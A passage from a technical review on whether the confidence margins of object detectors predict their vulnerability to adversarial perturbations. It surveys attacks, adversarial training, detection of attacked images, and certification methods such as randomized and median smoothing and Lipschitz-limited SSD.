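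To find the cause, they recorded the highest score for each object among the boxes that overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there was no such box. Some objects' scores fell straight to zero, while the objects still detected kept nearly the same high scores as before. If a strange background merely weakened the detector's confidence, many scores should have fallen from high to middling.

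A second measurement gives the size of the two effects. An object has a usable box if some box overlaps it by at least 0.5 and scores at least 0.01. The rows sort the new backgrounds by how often each kind of object appears in such scenes. The change in score covers only objects that had a usable box both before and after the background changed.

| Fit between object and background | Change in share of objects with a usable box | Change in average score |
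|---|---|---|
| worst fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| best fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Lowering the threshold almost to zero recovered only some of the missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that background changes mostly stop the detector from forming a candidate at all.

This suggests that the score margin is a poor predictor of which detections fall. At a threshold of 0.25, a detection scoring 0.9 has a margin of 3.3 logits, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.01 is 6.8 logits. If a change of background lowers some objects' scores by that much and leaves others unchanged, a difference of one or two logits in the clean margin hardly matters. The outcome then depends mainly on which group an object belongs to, and it may not be possible to tell that from its clean score.

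The result may not carry over to small adversarial perturbations. A box that keeps a score of 0.9 but slips from an IoU of 0.51 to 0.49 also counts as zero, so some of the sudden losses may be box shifts rather than drops in confidence. The study also doesn't report the clean scores of the lost objects. They may have had the narrowest margins, in which case the margin would have predicted the losses well.

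Replacing the background is also one large change, and the study compares only the results before and after it. The networks' raw outputs change continuously with the pixels, so if the old background were gradually blended into the new one, each candidate's score would pass through every value in between. The recorded score could still jump when a box's IoU crossed 0.5. An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the score falls below t, and the first-order estimate applies only to the path up to that point.

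Scores don't always collapse under attack. The patches on GDINO-Tiny and the infrared attack that Yong and colleagues reproduced left most people with intermediate detection scores. Even within *ContextShift*, the pattern depends on the background. When blurry random noise replaced the scene, the share of objects with a usable box and the average score fell by similar amounts, 8.4% and 6.3%.

*ContextShift* shows that a detector can rely on context so heavily that it misses an object whose own pixels have hardly changed. Part of that reliance comes from the training data. After Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO with about 11,000 altered images added to the usual set, it missed 9% to 21% fewer objects on held-out images, depending on the kind of alteration.

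### Size, occlusion and class

Confidence could also be related to fragility even if the margin has no effect. Suppose an attack hides 60% of small objects and 20% of large ones, whatever their scores, and that 80% of the low-confidence detections are small but only 20% of the high-confidence ones are. The attack hides 52% of the low-confidence group (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and 28% of the high-confidence group. The odds of success differ by a factor of 2.8 between the groups, although confidence makes no difference at any given size. Li and Shafto found the same factor for suppression on Faster R-CNN in a regression that didn't control for size, but the match doesn't mean that size explains their result.

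Size does affect detection when everything else about the object stays the same. Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects in place and filled the gap with matching background. On average across the five detectors, shrinking objects increased misses by 106%, and enlarging them reduced misses by 8.5%. Changing the background also affected small objects most. With the noise background, the share of objects with a usable box fell by 22% among small objects, compared with 8.4% overall. Nobody attacked these images, so it is an inference that objects that are easier to miss are also easier to hide with a perturbation.

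The evidence on occlusion is thin and inconclusive. Grounding DINO's scores did not fall when clutter hid the target, so partly hidden objects do not necessarily get low confidence scores. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, at a threshold of 0.50, the attack removed every detection within about 75 steps in a photograph with separate objects, but needed about 580 steps in one where an orange lies inside a person's bounding box. Overlapping objects may therefore be harder to remove, but this comparison uses only one photograph of each kind.

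Li and Shafto assumed that a detector's weaker classes are easier to attack and also get lower confidence, so class could confound the relationship between confidence and vulnerability. Their trend held when they added class accuracy to the regression, but they didn't include how often each class appears in the training data. Class frequency probably matters for robustness too, since Winter and colleagues mention a form of adversarial training designed to correct for class imbalance.

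Four controls would separate the margin from these factors:

- **The same detection at two thresholds.** Find the smallest perturbation that takes one detection below 0.5, then the smallest that takes it below 0.25. Size, class, occlusion and surroundings stay fixed while the margin changes. The second perturbation can't be smaller than the first, so the informative result is whether it grows in proportion to the margin in logits.
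- **Matched pairs.** Compare detections of the same class with similar box areas and similar visible fractions but different scores. COCO's own size limits, 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, are too coarse for this, because a box of 95 by 95 pixels has more than eight times the area of one of 33 by 33.
- **Regression on distance.** Use the smallest perturbation as the outcome, with box size, visible fraction and class as extra predictors. The first-order estimate says that log(distance) = log(margin) − log(slope). If slope is unrelated to margin once these predictors are included, the coefficient on log(margin) should be close to 1. A coefficient near 0 would mean that steeper slopes cancel the wider margins.
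- **Deliberate changes.** Paste the same object at two sizes, or cover part of it with a grey square, and then attack both versions. If the two versions have equal margins but need different perturbations, size or occlusion has an effect of its own.

The number of candidates above t belongs among the predictors as well, since large objects probably have more of them.

### Attacks that remove everything or nothing

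Confidence can predict which detections fall at a given perturbation budget only if some fall and others survive. In much of the recent work on detectors, nearly all detections fall or nearly all survive.

Yahn and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on twelve transformer detectors, changing each pixel value by at most 0.031 (about 8/255). The version that makes objects vanish reduced mean average precision on COCO from 42–63 to 0.9–5.1. At that perturbation size, almost every detection presumably disappears, whatever its confidence on the clean image.

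The general version of the attack, which disturbs boxes and classes together, left more for some detectors, such as 25.6 out of 62.9 on DETA. Yahn and colleagues examined its failures and found that it most often failed to disturb the central subject of the photograph, such as a person. This would fit the margin idea if central subjects are large and score highly, but the paper doesn't report their scores. Yahn and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the attack concentrating on the wrong pixels. In one failed case, it put much of its weight on a distant person and produced many false boxes there.

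Winter and colleagues' benchmark tested attacks on seven detectors using PASCAL VOC images. OSFD, an attack that distorts a network's internal features, reduced mean average precision by more than 84% on six of them when its perturbations were computed on YOLOv3. On the seventh, the transformer detector DINO, the drop was 27%, and the other attacks in the benchmark caused drops of less than 5%. But the benchmark never computed perturbations on DINO itself. When Yahn and colleagues directly attacked a DINO detector with the same type of backbone, its score fell from 56.8 to 7.3. The same design can therefore appear to resist perturbations computed on other models but fail when the attacker can compute them on the detector itself.

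Smaller differences, such as a change of implementation or image size, can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tried the vanishing attack by Chow and colleagues on two implementations of YOLOv3. The attack lowered mean average precision from 78.7% to 17.2% on the implementation it came with, but only from 75.8% to 66.9% on the other. They also tested Yahn and colleagues' attack on DETR, with the perturbation capped at 30 out of 255. Mean average precision was 13.2% on the images at the size the attack had used, and 66.6% after they resized the images to their original dimensions.

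If a transferred or resized perturbation has little effect, that is weak evidence of how close the detections were to the threshold, because the perturbation no longer follows the gradient of the detector under test. Such a perturbation may also make the margin look more useful than it is, since in classifiers, unoptimized perturbations mostly change predictions on images with small margins.

A useful test needs a perturbation budget at which an attack computed on the detector itself succeeds against roughly half the detections. Huang and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers at 0.375/255, which suggests that the budget for ordinary detectors may be well below 1/255. The attacked images would then have to stay in floating-point form. Suppression is also harder to test. Winter and colleagues had to leave vanishing attacks out of their main benchmark because they found no recent one with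 public code.

### Does adversarial training strengthen the link?

Results on classifiers suggest that adversarial training would make a detection's confidence on a clean image predict how easily a perturbation changes it, although the two exceptions that Ngnawé and colleagues found show that the training doesn't guarantee this. Adversarial training would also let some detections survive where otherwise all would fall, so that they could be ranked by how easily they change.

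Researchers have trained detectors this way since at least 2019, when *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* extended the method from classifiers. Detectors complicate the method because they have separate losses for classes and box positions, and the paper analyses how these interact. Training against one kind of error may leave a detector vulnerable to another, and a network with even slopes for its class scores could still have boxes that move easily.

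Winter and colleagues give the most recent figures. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on attacked VOC images, then measured its mean average precision (in per cent) on clean and attacked test images. EBAD is an attack that changes class labels, and the numbers after its name are the maximum change allowed to each pixel value, out of 255. CAA also changes class labels, and it exploits the context of objects.

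| Further training on | Clean | EBAD, 10 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA images | 72.2 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD images raised the detector's score against that attack from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered its clean accuracy by about two points. Under OSFD, the detector got better at both locating objects (APloc rose from 5.2 to 73.8) and classifying them (the share of objects found with the right class rose from 25.6% to 78.1%). Training on a combination of attacks with different aims gave the strongest all-round defence.

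These gains probably overstate how much farther the detections are from the threshold, because Winter and colleagues seem to have computed the test perturbations on YOLOv3 before the extra training. The detector trained on OSFD images did as well on images attacked by EBAD at 10 as on clean ones, and one trained on EBAD images did better on the attacked images than on clean ones (70.0 against 68.7), which would be odd if the attack had targeted the trained detector. Training on clean images alone also more than doubled the result against EBAD at 10. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match with the test data, but the perturbations may also have fitted the original weights and lost their effect once the weights changed. An attacker who computed new perturbations on the trained detector would probably do more damage.

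The method also differs from the one used for most robust classifiers, which are usually trained on new perturbations computed against their weights as those weights change. Training on fixed images makes a detector resist particular patterns, but doesn't necessarily make its slopes more even across detections.

Confidence may be more closely linked to robustness in detectors that inherit their robustness from classifiers. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) notes that adversarial training needs a lot of data, while detection datasets are usually small. It proposes starting from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, that was already adversarially trained as a classifier on a larger dataset. Winter and colleagues report that this improves robustness considerably without changes to the detector's design. If margin consistency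 arises because the layers before the last one stretch distances evenly, as Ngnawé and colleagues suppose, a detector built on such a backbone should inherit some of it. Box positions and duplicates would still cause errors.

No study of adversarially trained detectors appears to have reported results for individual detections, so this remains a prediction. Even studies that report confidence give averages. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to find cars in aerial photographs, using fewer than 1,000 training images per site, with everything outside the annotated boxes blacked out and patches of random pixels placed on the cars. Against adversarial patches on car roofs, the detector's average confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with the best competing defences. That average could rise because every car scored somewhat higher or because a minority of cars went from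 nearly zero back to 0.9. Only in the first case would the patch now lower each car's score by fewer logits. The second would resemble the pattern in *ContextShift*, where an object either kept its score or lost it entirely.

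## Can the margin serve as a warning or a guarantee?

Every experiment so far began with an image known to be clean. A detector in use may receive an image that someone has already perturbed, and its scores are then those after the attack. A box that scores 0.35 may have scored 0.35 or 0.95 on the clean image. A suppressed object leaves no box to inspect, and fabricated boxes can score high enough that a user who distrusts only low scores would accept them.

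A guarantee must cover every perturbation within a budget. The clean margin gives a guarantee only when combined with a Lipschitz constant. The main method for certifying whole detectors uses noisy copies of the image instead.

### Confidence after an attack

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports how well several scores separate clean images from attacked ones on 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack used ten gradient steps and was not adapted to any defence. The table gives the AUROC at three limits on the change to each pixel value.

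| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| agreement across altered copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| movement of the internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means that confidence was higher on a random attacked image than on a random clean one about 98% of the time. The attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so confidence in the wrong class keeps rising. A user who treated low confidence as a sign of attack would have flagged the clean images.

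Reversing the test to flag unusually confident images would give 0.977 at 8/255, but an attacker can evade it. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the decision boundary with a small margin, and an attacker who knows which confidence values raise an alarm can aim for an ordinary one.

To measure agreement, the researchers made six altered copies of each image by rotating it 2 degrees, raising its brightness or contrast by a tenth, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly or compressing it as a JPEG. The score averages the share of copies that keep the original label and one minus the average change in confidence. The method in the last row of the table uses the same copies but measures how far the network's final features move. It did best at all three caps.

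The researchers then attacked four of the networks again, using an objective that also rewards keeping the wrong label stable across the altered copies. A weight in the objective sets how much this stability counts.

| Weight on stability | Success at 4/255 | AUROC of agreement | Success at 8/255 | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
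| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, attacked images are more stable than clean ones, so agreement ranks them in the wrong order. But most of those attacks no longer change the label, and the researchers conclude that this attacker can rarely fool the model while keeping the image stable. In the middle row, however, the attack at 8/255 still succeeds on 86% of images, while the AUROC has dropped to 0.67. The researchers didn't test stronger objectives and don't claim robustness.

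Agreement is also worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary mistakes on clean images. Its AUROC averaged 0.819 across 16 convolutional classifiers, against 0.876 for confidence, and it needs seven runs of the network per image instead of one.

### How large a margin can an attacked image have?

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view of attacked images, namely that their margins must be small if the perturbation is. The Lipschitz inequality limits how far the logits can move. An attacker who changes the label has to use some of that movement to cancel the clean margin, and only the rest can build up a margin for the wrong class. Under the L2 norm,

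attacked margin ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖ − clean margin

With L = 1 and a perturbation of size 0.3, an image's clean margin and its margin after a label change can add up to at most 0.42. An image with a clean margin of 0.30 can have a margin of at most 0.12 after its label changes, and an image with a clean margin above 0.42 can't change label.

The user doesn't know the clean margin, but it can't be negative, so refusing every image with a margin of at most √2·L·ε catches every successful attack within the budget ε. It also refuses every clean image with a margin that small. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction. At a budget of 0.3, they report a false alarm rate of 31.5%, compared with 59.0% for refusing images whose guaranteed radius is below ε. The two rules are algebraically identical for the same L, so the difference presumably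 comes from how the baseline computes its radii.

Ordinary networks have no usable L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. They run a small attack of their own on the incoming image z, limited to ε, which yields a nearby image z′. With q for the margin of the class predicted for z, the estimate and the rule for refusing the image are

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε)

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε

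Substituting the first formula into the second gives q(z′) ≤ 0, so the system rejects an image exactly when its own small attack changes the label.

That rule makes sense even without a Lipschitz constant. If an attacker changed an image's label with a perturbation no larger than ε, the original image lies within ε of the result, so a good enough search around the result should find a label change. The same search also flags clean images with an input margin below ε, so the false alarms are the fragile clean images. In effect, the system tests the input margin rather than the logit margin.

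The table shows the share of clean images that the system refused. The system caught all the successful attacks on the first two networks and at least 99.5% on the third.

| L2 budget | SortNet, known L (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 34.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | – | 54.8% |

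These figures also explain how attacked images could receive such high confidence in the first study. A change of 2/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 0.43. At budgets of that size, the limit on the attacked margin is so loose that the system has to refuse most clean images to be safe.

Adversarial training helps here too. With a VGG16 trained on perturbed images, a refined version of the system rejected 32.2% of clean images at a budget of 0.5, down from 93.6%, and still detected at least 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that maximizes the wrong class's margin. None of these attacks got past the system on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. An attack aimed at making the system's own search fail would be a harder test.

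The formal guarantee covers less than the catch rate suggests. For the ordinary VGG16 at a budget of 0.1, 76% of the successful attacks met the condition that guarantees refusal. That condition compares L′ with a quantity computed from the clean image, so researchers can check it in an experiment, but a user can't check it for an incoming image.

For a detector, the same idea would mean running small suppression and fabrication attacks on every frame and distrusting the boxes that vanish or appear. This is an extrapolation, since Zhang and colleagues tested only classifiers. At the usual budgets, the test would probably reject almost every box from an ordinary detector, because Chow and colleagues' attacks left so few detections intact at 0.031.

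### Low-confidence boxes that may be attacked objects

The evidence on detectors concerns printed patches, not faint perturbations. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) defend a self-driving car's camera against patches that hide stop signs, people and vehicles. In their scatter plot for stop signs, boxes with high confidence were rarely false, but a box below 0.5 could be either an attacked sign or a false alarm. Lowering the confidence threshold to recover a hidden sign would therefore also let in false boxes.

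Disagreement between detectors worked better. For each frame, Wu and colleagues generate ten variants of a YOLO detector, using a small network that turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights. Each variant also receives its own copy of the image, with the pixels inside every 4 by 4 block shuffled differently. A patch rarely fools all the variants equally, so their objectness scores vary more for an attacked sign than for an ordinary false box. The system accepts boxes that score at least 0.5, and lower-scoring boxes only if they are among the ten candidates in the frame whose scores vary most.

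In the stop sign test, the patch defeated the undefended detector in 72.8% of frames. When the system accepted any box from any variant, the patch's success rate fell to 19.5%, but mean average precision on clean COCO images also fell, from 56.2% to 42.4%. Using the disagreement rule together with the original detector's boxes raised clean precision to 54.1%, and Wu and colleagues report no loss of protection.

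Running ten variants slows the system from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. Wu and colleagues therefore built a second mode that runs the variants only when an object the detector has been tracking disappears abruptly and stays missing for more than three frames. This mode averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack. Its warning comes from the object's history, so it can't help with an object the detector never found.

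Both modes assume an attacker who can't change every pixel and doesn't know the random numbers. A perturbation that covers the whole image and is optimized against many variants at once might fool them more evenly, which would make the spread across variants less informative.

### Guarantees from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the class that wins the vote. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The guaranteed L2 radius, as given in *Position* (2025), a paper on why such guarantees don't yet make a model secure, is

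r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. If p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.1 and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.32. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states the simpler condition that the winning class needs more than half the vote, and adds that a wider gap between the shares gives a larger radius.

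The margin in this formula comes from the vote shares, which depend on how the classifier labels noisy copies of the image. The formula doesn't include the confidence on the clean image. An image with a clean confidence of 0.99 that keeps its label in only 60% of noisy copies gets a radius of 0.06, while one with a clean confidence of 0.6 that keeps its label in 95% of copies gets 0.41.

The guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original classifier, and it holds only with a chosen probability because the vote is a sample. The sample size also limits the guaranteed radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% sure only that the true share of noisy copies with that label is at least 0.993. At σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of about 0.62, however stable the image is.

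Recent work addresses both weaknesses, the noise and the number of runs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a model to remove noise from the images before they reach the classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the image, which brings the local slope back into the calculation. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both papers deal with classifiers.

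### Median smoothing for boxes

*Detection as Regression* (2020) extends smoothing to detectors by taking the median of the box coordinates. A detector returns numbers as well as labels, and a majority vote doesn't work for coordinates. Averaging doesn't work well because one wildly wrong coordinate can shift an average by any amount.

The method relies on a bound for Gaussian noise. If an event occurs on a share p of the noisy copies of one image, it occurs on a share between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ) of the noisy copies of any image at L2 distance ε. Here σ is the noise's standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For a median, p is one half, so the median over the perturbed image's noisy copies must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values on the clean image's noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, these are the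 34th and 66th percentiles for ε = 0.1, and the 16th and 84th for ε = 0.25.

By this rule, a box's median score stays above the threshold t if the lower percentile does. Each detection therefore has a guaranteed radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies on which its score exceeds t. The table applies this formula to two invented detections with σ = 0.25.

| Clean score | Share of noisy copies above t | Guaranteed L2 radius |
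|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 0.41 |

The detection with the much narrower clean margin gets the larger guarantee. This reversal doesn't have to happen, and scores that start high probably hold up better under noise, but the proof does not use the clean margin.

The same percentiles bound the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box. Each edge has a lowest and a highest possible position, which gives 16 extreme boxes. *Detection as Regression* computes the IoU of each one with the annotated box and certifies the detection only if the smallest IoU is high enough. Suppose the annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels, the detected box matches it exactly, and each edge can move 10 pixels either way. The IoU is lowest when all four edges move inwards, which leaves an 80 by 80 box with an IoU of 0.64. If the edges can move 15 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.49, and the detection fails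 a requirement of 0.5 however high its score.

Certified radii also look smaller on full-sized images. An L2 radius of 0.41, spread evenly over a 640 by 640 colour image, changes each pixel value by less than 0.1/255, far below the budgets in most attack papers. A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the detector then has to find objects in noisier images.

Median smoothing is also slow because it runs the detector many times. According to *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), it used 2,000 runs for one smoothed output, which would take about 30 seconds per image at the 66.9 frames per second that Wu and colleagues measured for a small YOLO. Later work described in *LipSSD* uses formal verification, which calculates limits on every output directly. One 2025 method bounds the worst-case IoU for detectors that find a single object. Another certifies a modified YOLOv2 that finds runways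 in crops of 128 by 128 pixels. Lébé and colleagues judge that neither yet applies to large detectors and datasets.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) gives a guarantee against patches that hide objects. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked, and combines the boxes it finds with those from the full image. An object counts as certified if, for every position the patch could take, the detector still finds a good box in some copy where the mask covers the whole patch. The proof again depends on something other than the clean score, here whether the object can still be detected with part of the image masked. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this defence barely changed clean precision (55.7% against 56.2%) but took about 97 times as long as the plain detector.

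### A detector with a limited slope

If a detector had a small known Lipschitz constant, a single run would be enough to turn its margins into guarantees. Lébé and colleagues came closest to this with a version of SSD in which most layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They chose SSD because the constant is still hard to limit in the attention layers of transformers and in some parts of YOLO and two-stage detectors.

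The limits cover the backbone, the extra layers that produce maps at several scales, and the part that scores classes. They don't cover the part that predicts box positions, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can do that kind of task. Confidence thresholding and non-maximum suppression are unchanged. A second variant, SLipSSD, rescales the outputs of its layers, which loosens the limits and improves accuracy on clean images.

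The table gives mean average precision, in per cent, under the three attacks by Chow and colleagues. The L2 budget is 3 on PASCAL VOC, which is about 1.5/255 per value if spread evenly over a 300 by 300 image. On the driving dataset KITTI it is 1, or about 0.14/255 per value if spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Suppression | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
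| VOC, ordinary SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| VOC, SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
| VOC, LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 |
| KITTI, ordinary SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 34.8 |
| KITTI, SLipSSD | 80.0 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 76.3 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 |

On KITTI the protection barely lowers clean precision at this budget, while on VOC the most robust version loses 22 points. Results on a runway dataset were in between. LipSSD kept its clean precision (94.8 against 95.1) but fell to 47.7 under suppression, while the ordinary SSD fell to 16.0.

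Lébé and colleagues also combined the limits with adversarial training and tested on VOC at a budget of 5. Under mislabelling attacks, which the training didn't include, the limited detector scored 53.7 and the ordinary SSD with the same training scored 38.4. Under suppression attacks, their scores were close (34.7 against 33.1), and under the attacks used in training, the ordinary SSD did slightly better.

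These results cover whole test sets under particular attacks, and none is broken down by clean score. They show that limiting the slopes makes a detector harder to attack, as the first-order estimate predicts, but not that its narrow-margin detections are the ones the attacks change. Lébé and colleagues state that their work doesn't provide a certified detector.

### Why thresholds and duplicates get in the way

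LipSSD has a partial guarantee. Its constrained layers all have a limit of at most 1, except for a pooling layer with a limit of 3. If these limits hold, a candidate whose top class leads the next by 2 logits keeps that class under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 2/(3·√2), or about 0.47. It is difficult to extend this guarantee from one candidate's class to the detector's final list of boxes.

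Thresholding is the easier step because the Lipschitz inequality applies to each reported box separately. Ruling out false detections as well requires every background candidate to stay below the threshold t, so in a detector with 8,400 candidates, the one closest to t determines the guarantee for the whole image.

With non-maximum suppression, whether a box is kept depends on its neighbours. In the street photograph, the near pedestrian's box A scores 0.72, and the badly placed box that could replace it scores 0.55. Suppose a perturbation can move each logit by at most 0.5.

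| Box | Clean score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| badly placed box | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Box A is safely above the threshold of 0.30, but the two boxes' ranges overlap, so the badly placed box might outrank A and cause A to be deleted. A's logit can fall by 1.79 before A reaches the threshold, but the two boxes are guaranteed to stay in order only if each logit moves by less than 0.37. The guarantee for the reported box is therefore almost five times smaller than its score margin.

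The overlap between boxes can change too, because LipSSD doesn't limit how far its boxes can move. A proof for the full detector would have to bound the scores and positions of all competing candidates together. Smoothing avoids this analysis because it needs only the detector's final boxes. But it then has to match boxes across noisy copies of the image, and the number of boxes can differ from copy to copy.

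Even a complete guarantee would be limited because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a detector confidently reports a pedestrian where there is only a bollard, a certificate for that box guarantees that small perturbations will not remove the mistake.

### Ranking clean images for closer testing

The margin works best where the image is known to be clean and the perturbation isn't hostile. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* gives a guarantee of this limited kind for classifiers. An image's label can change only if its logit margin is no larger than √2 times the distance its logits move. The researchers applied their six mild changes to 1,000 unlabelled images, multiplied each image's largest logit movement by √2, and set a cut-off that 95% of the results don't exceed. Their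 rule certifies an image if its margin is above the cut-off. For an image drawn at random from the same source, the chance that the rule certifies it and its label still changes is at most 5%. The share of certified images whose labels change could be higher, because the rule may certify only a few.

The bound held in all 84 runs, and the worst run had 0.3% of images certified and then changed. The rule certified 23% of images on average, with 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another set of small photographs. Someone could build the same rule for a detector by recording how far each box's logit falls under mild changes, though suppression by neighbouring boxes would again need separate treatment. An attacker's perturbations break the rule's central assumption that new images behave like the calibration images.

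The defensible way to use the margin against attackers is before deployment, when a team can sort the detections on a set of trusted images by margin and attack the narrowest first. To search for fabrications, the team can start with the near-miss candidates, after removing duplicates and missed objects.

How much this saves depends on the detector. The bell-curve approximation used to estimate AUROC from Li and Shafto's data also gives the yield of such a search. On RetinaNet, attacking the least confident 20% of detections would find about 37% of those that the suppression attack can remove. On YOLOv3 it would find about 23%, barely more than the 20% expected from attacking detections at random. Their attack was indirect, so a direct one could give a higher or lower yield. The ranking would be far more efficient in the adversarially trained classifiers that Ngnawé and colleagues tested.

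A team that tests only detections with narrow margins would miss the confident ones that are easy to change. It should also attack a random sample from every confidence band to see how well the margin ranks detections by vulnerability on its own detector and threshold. If attacks change confident detections about as often as weak ones, the margin isn't a useful guide for that model, and the team should choose test cases by object size, class or surroundings instead.
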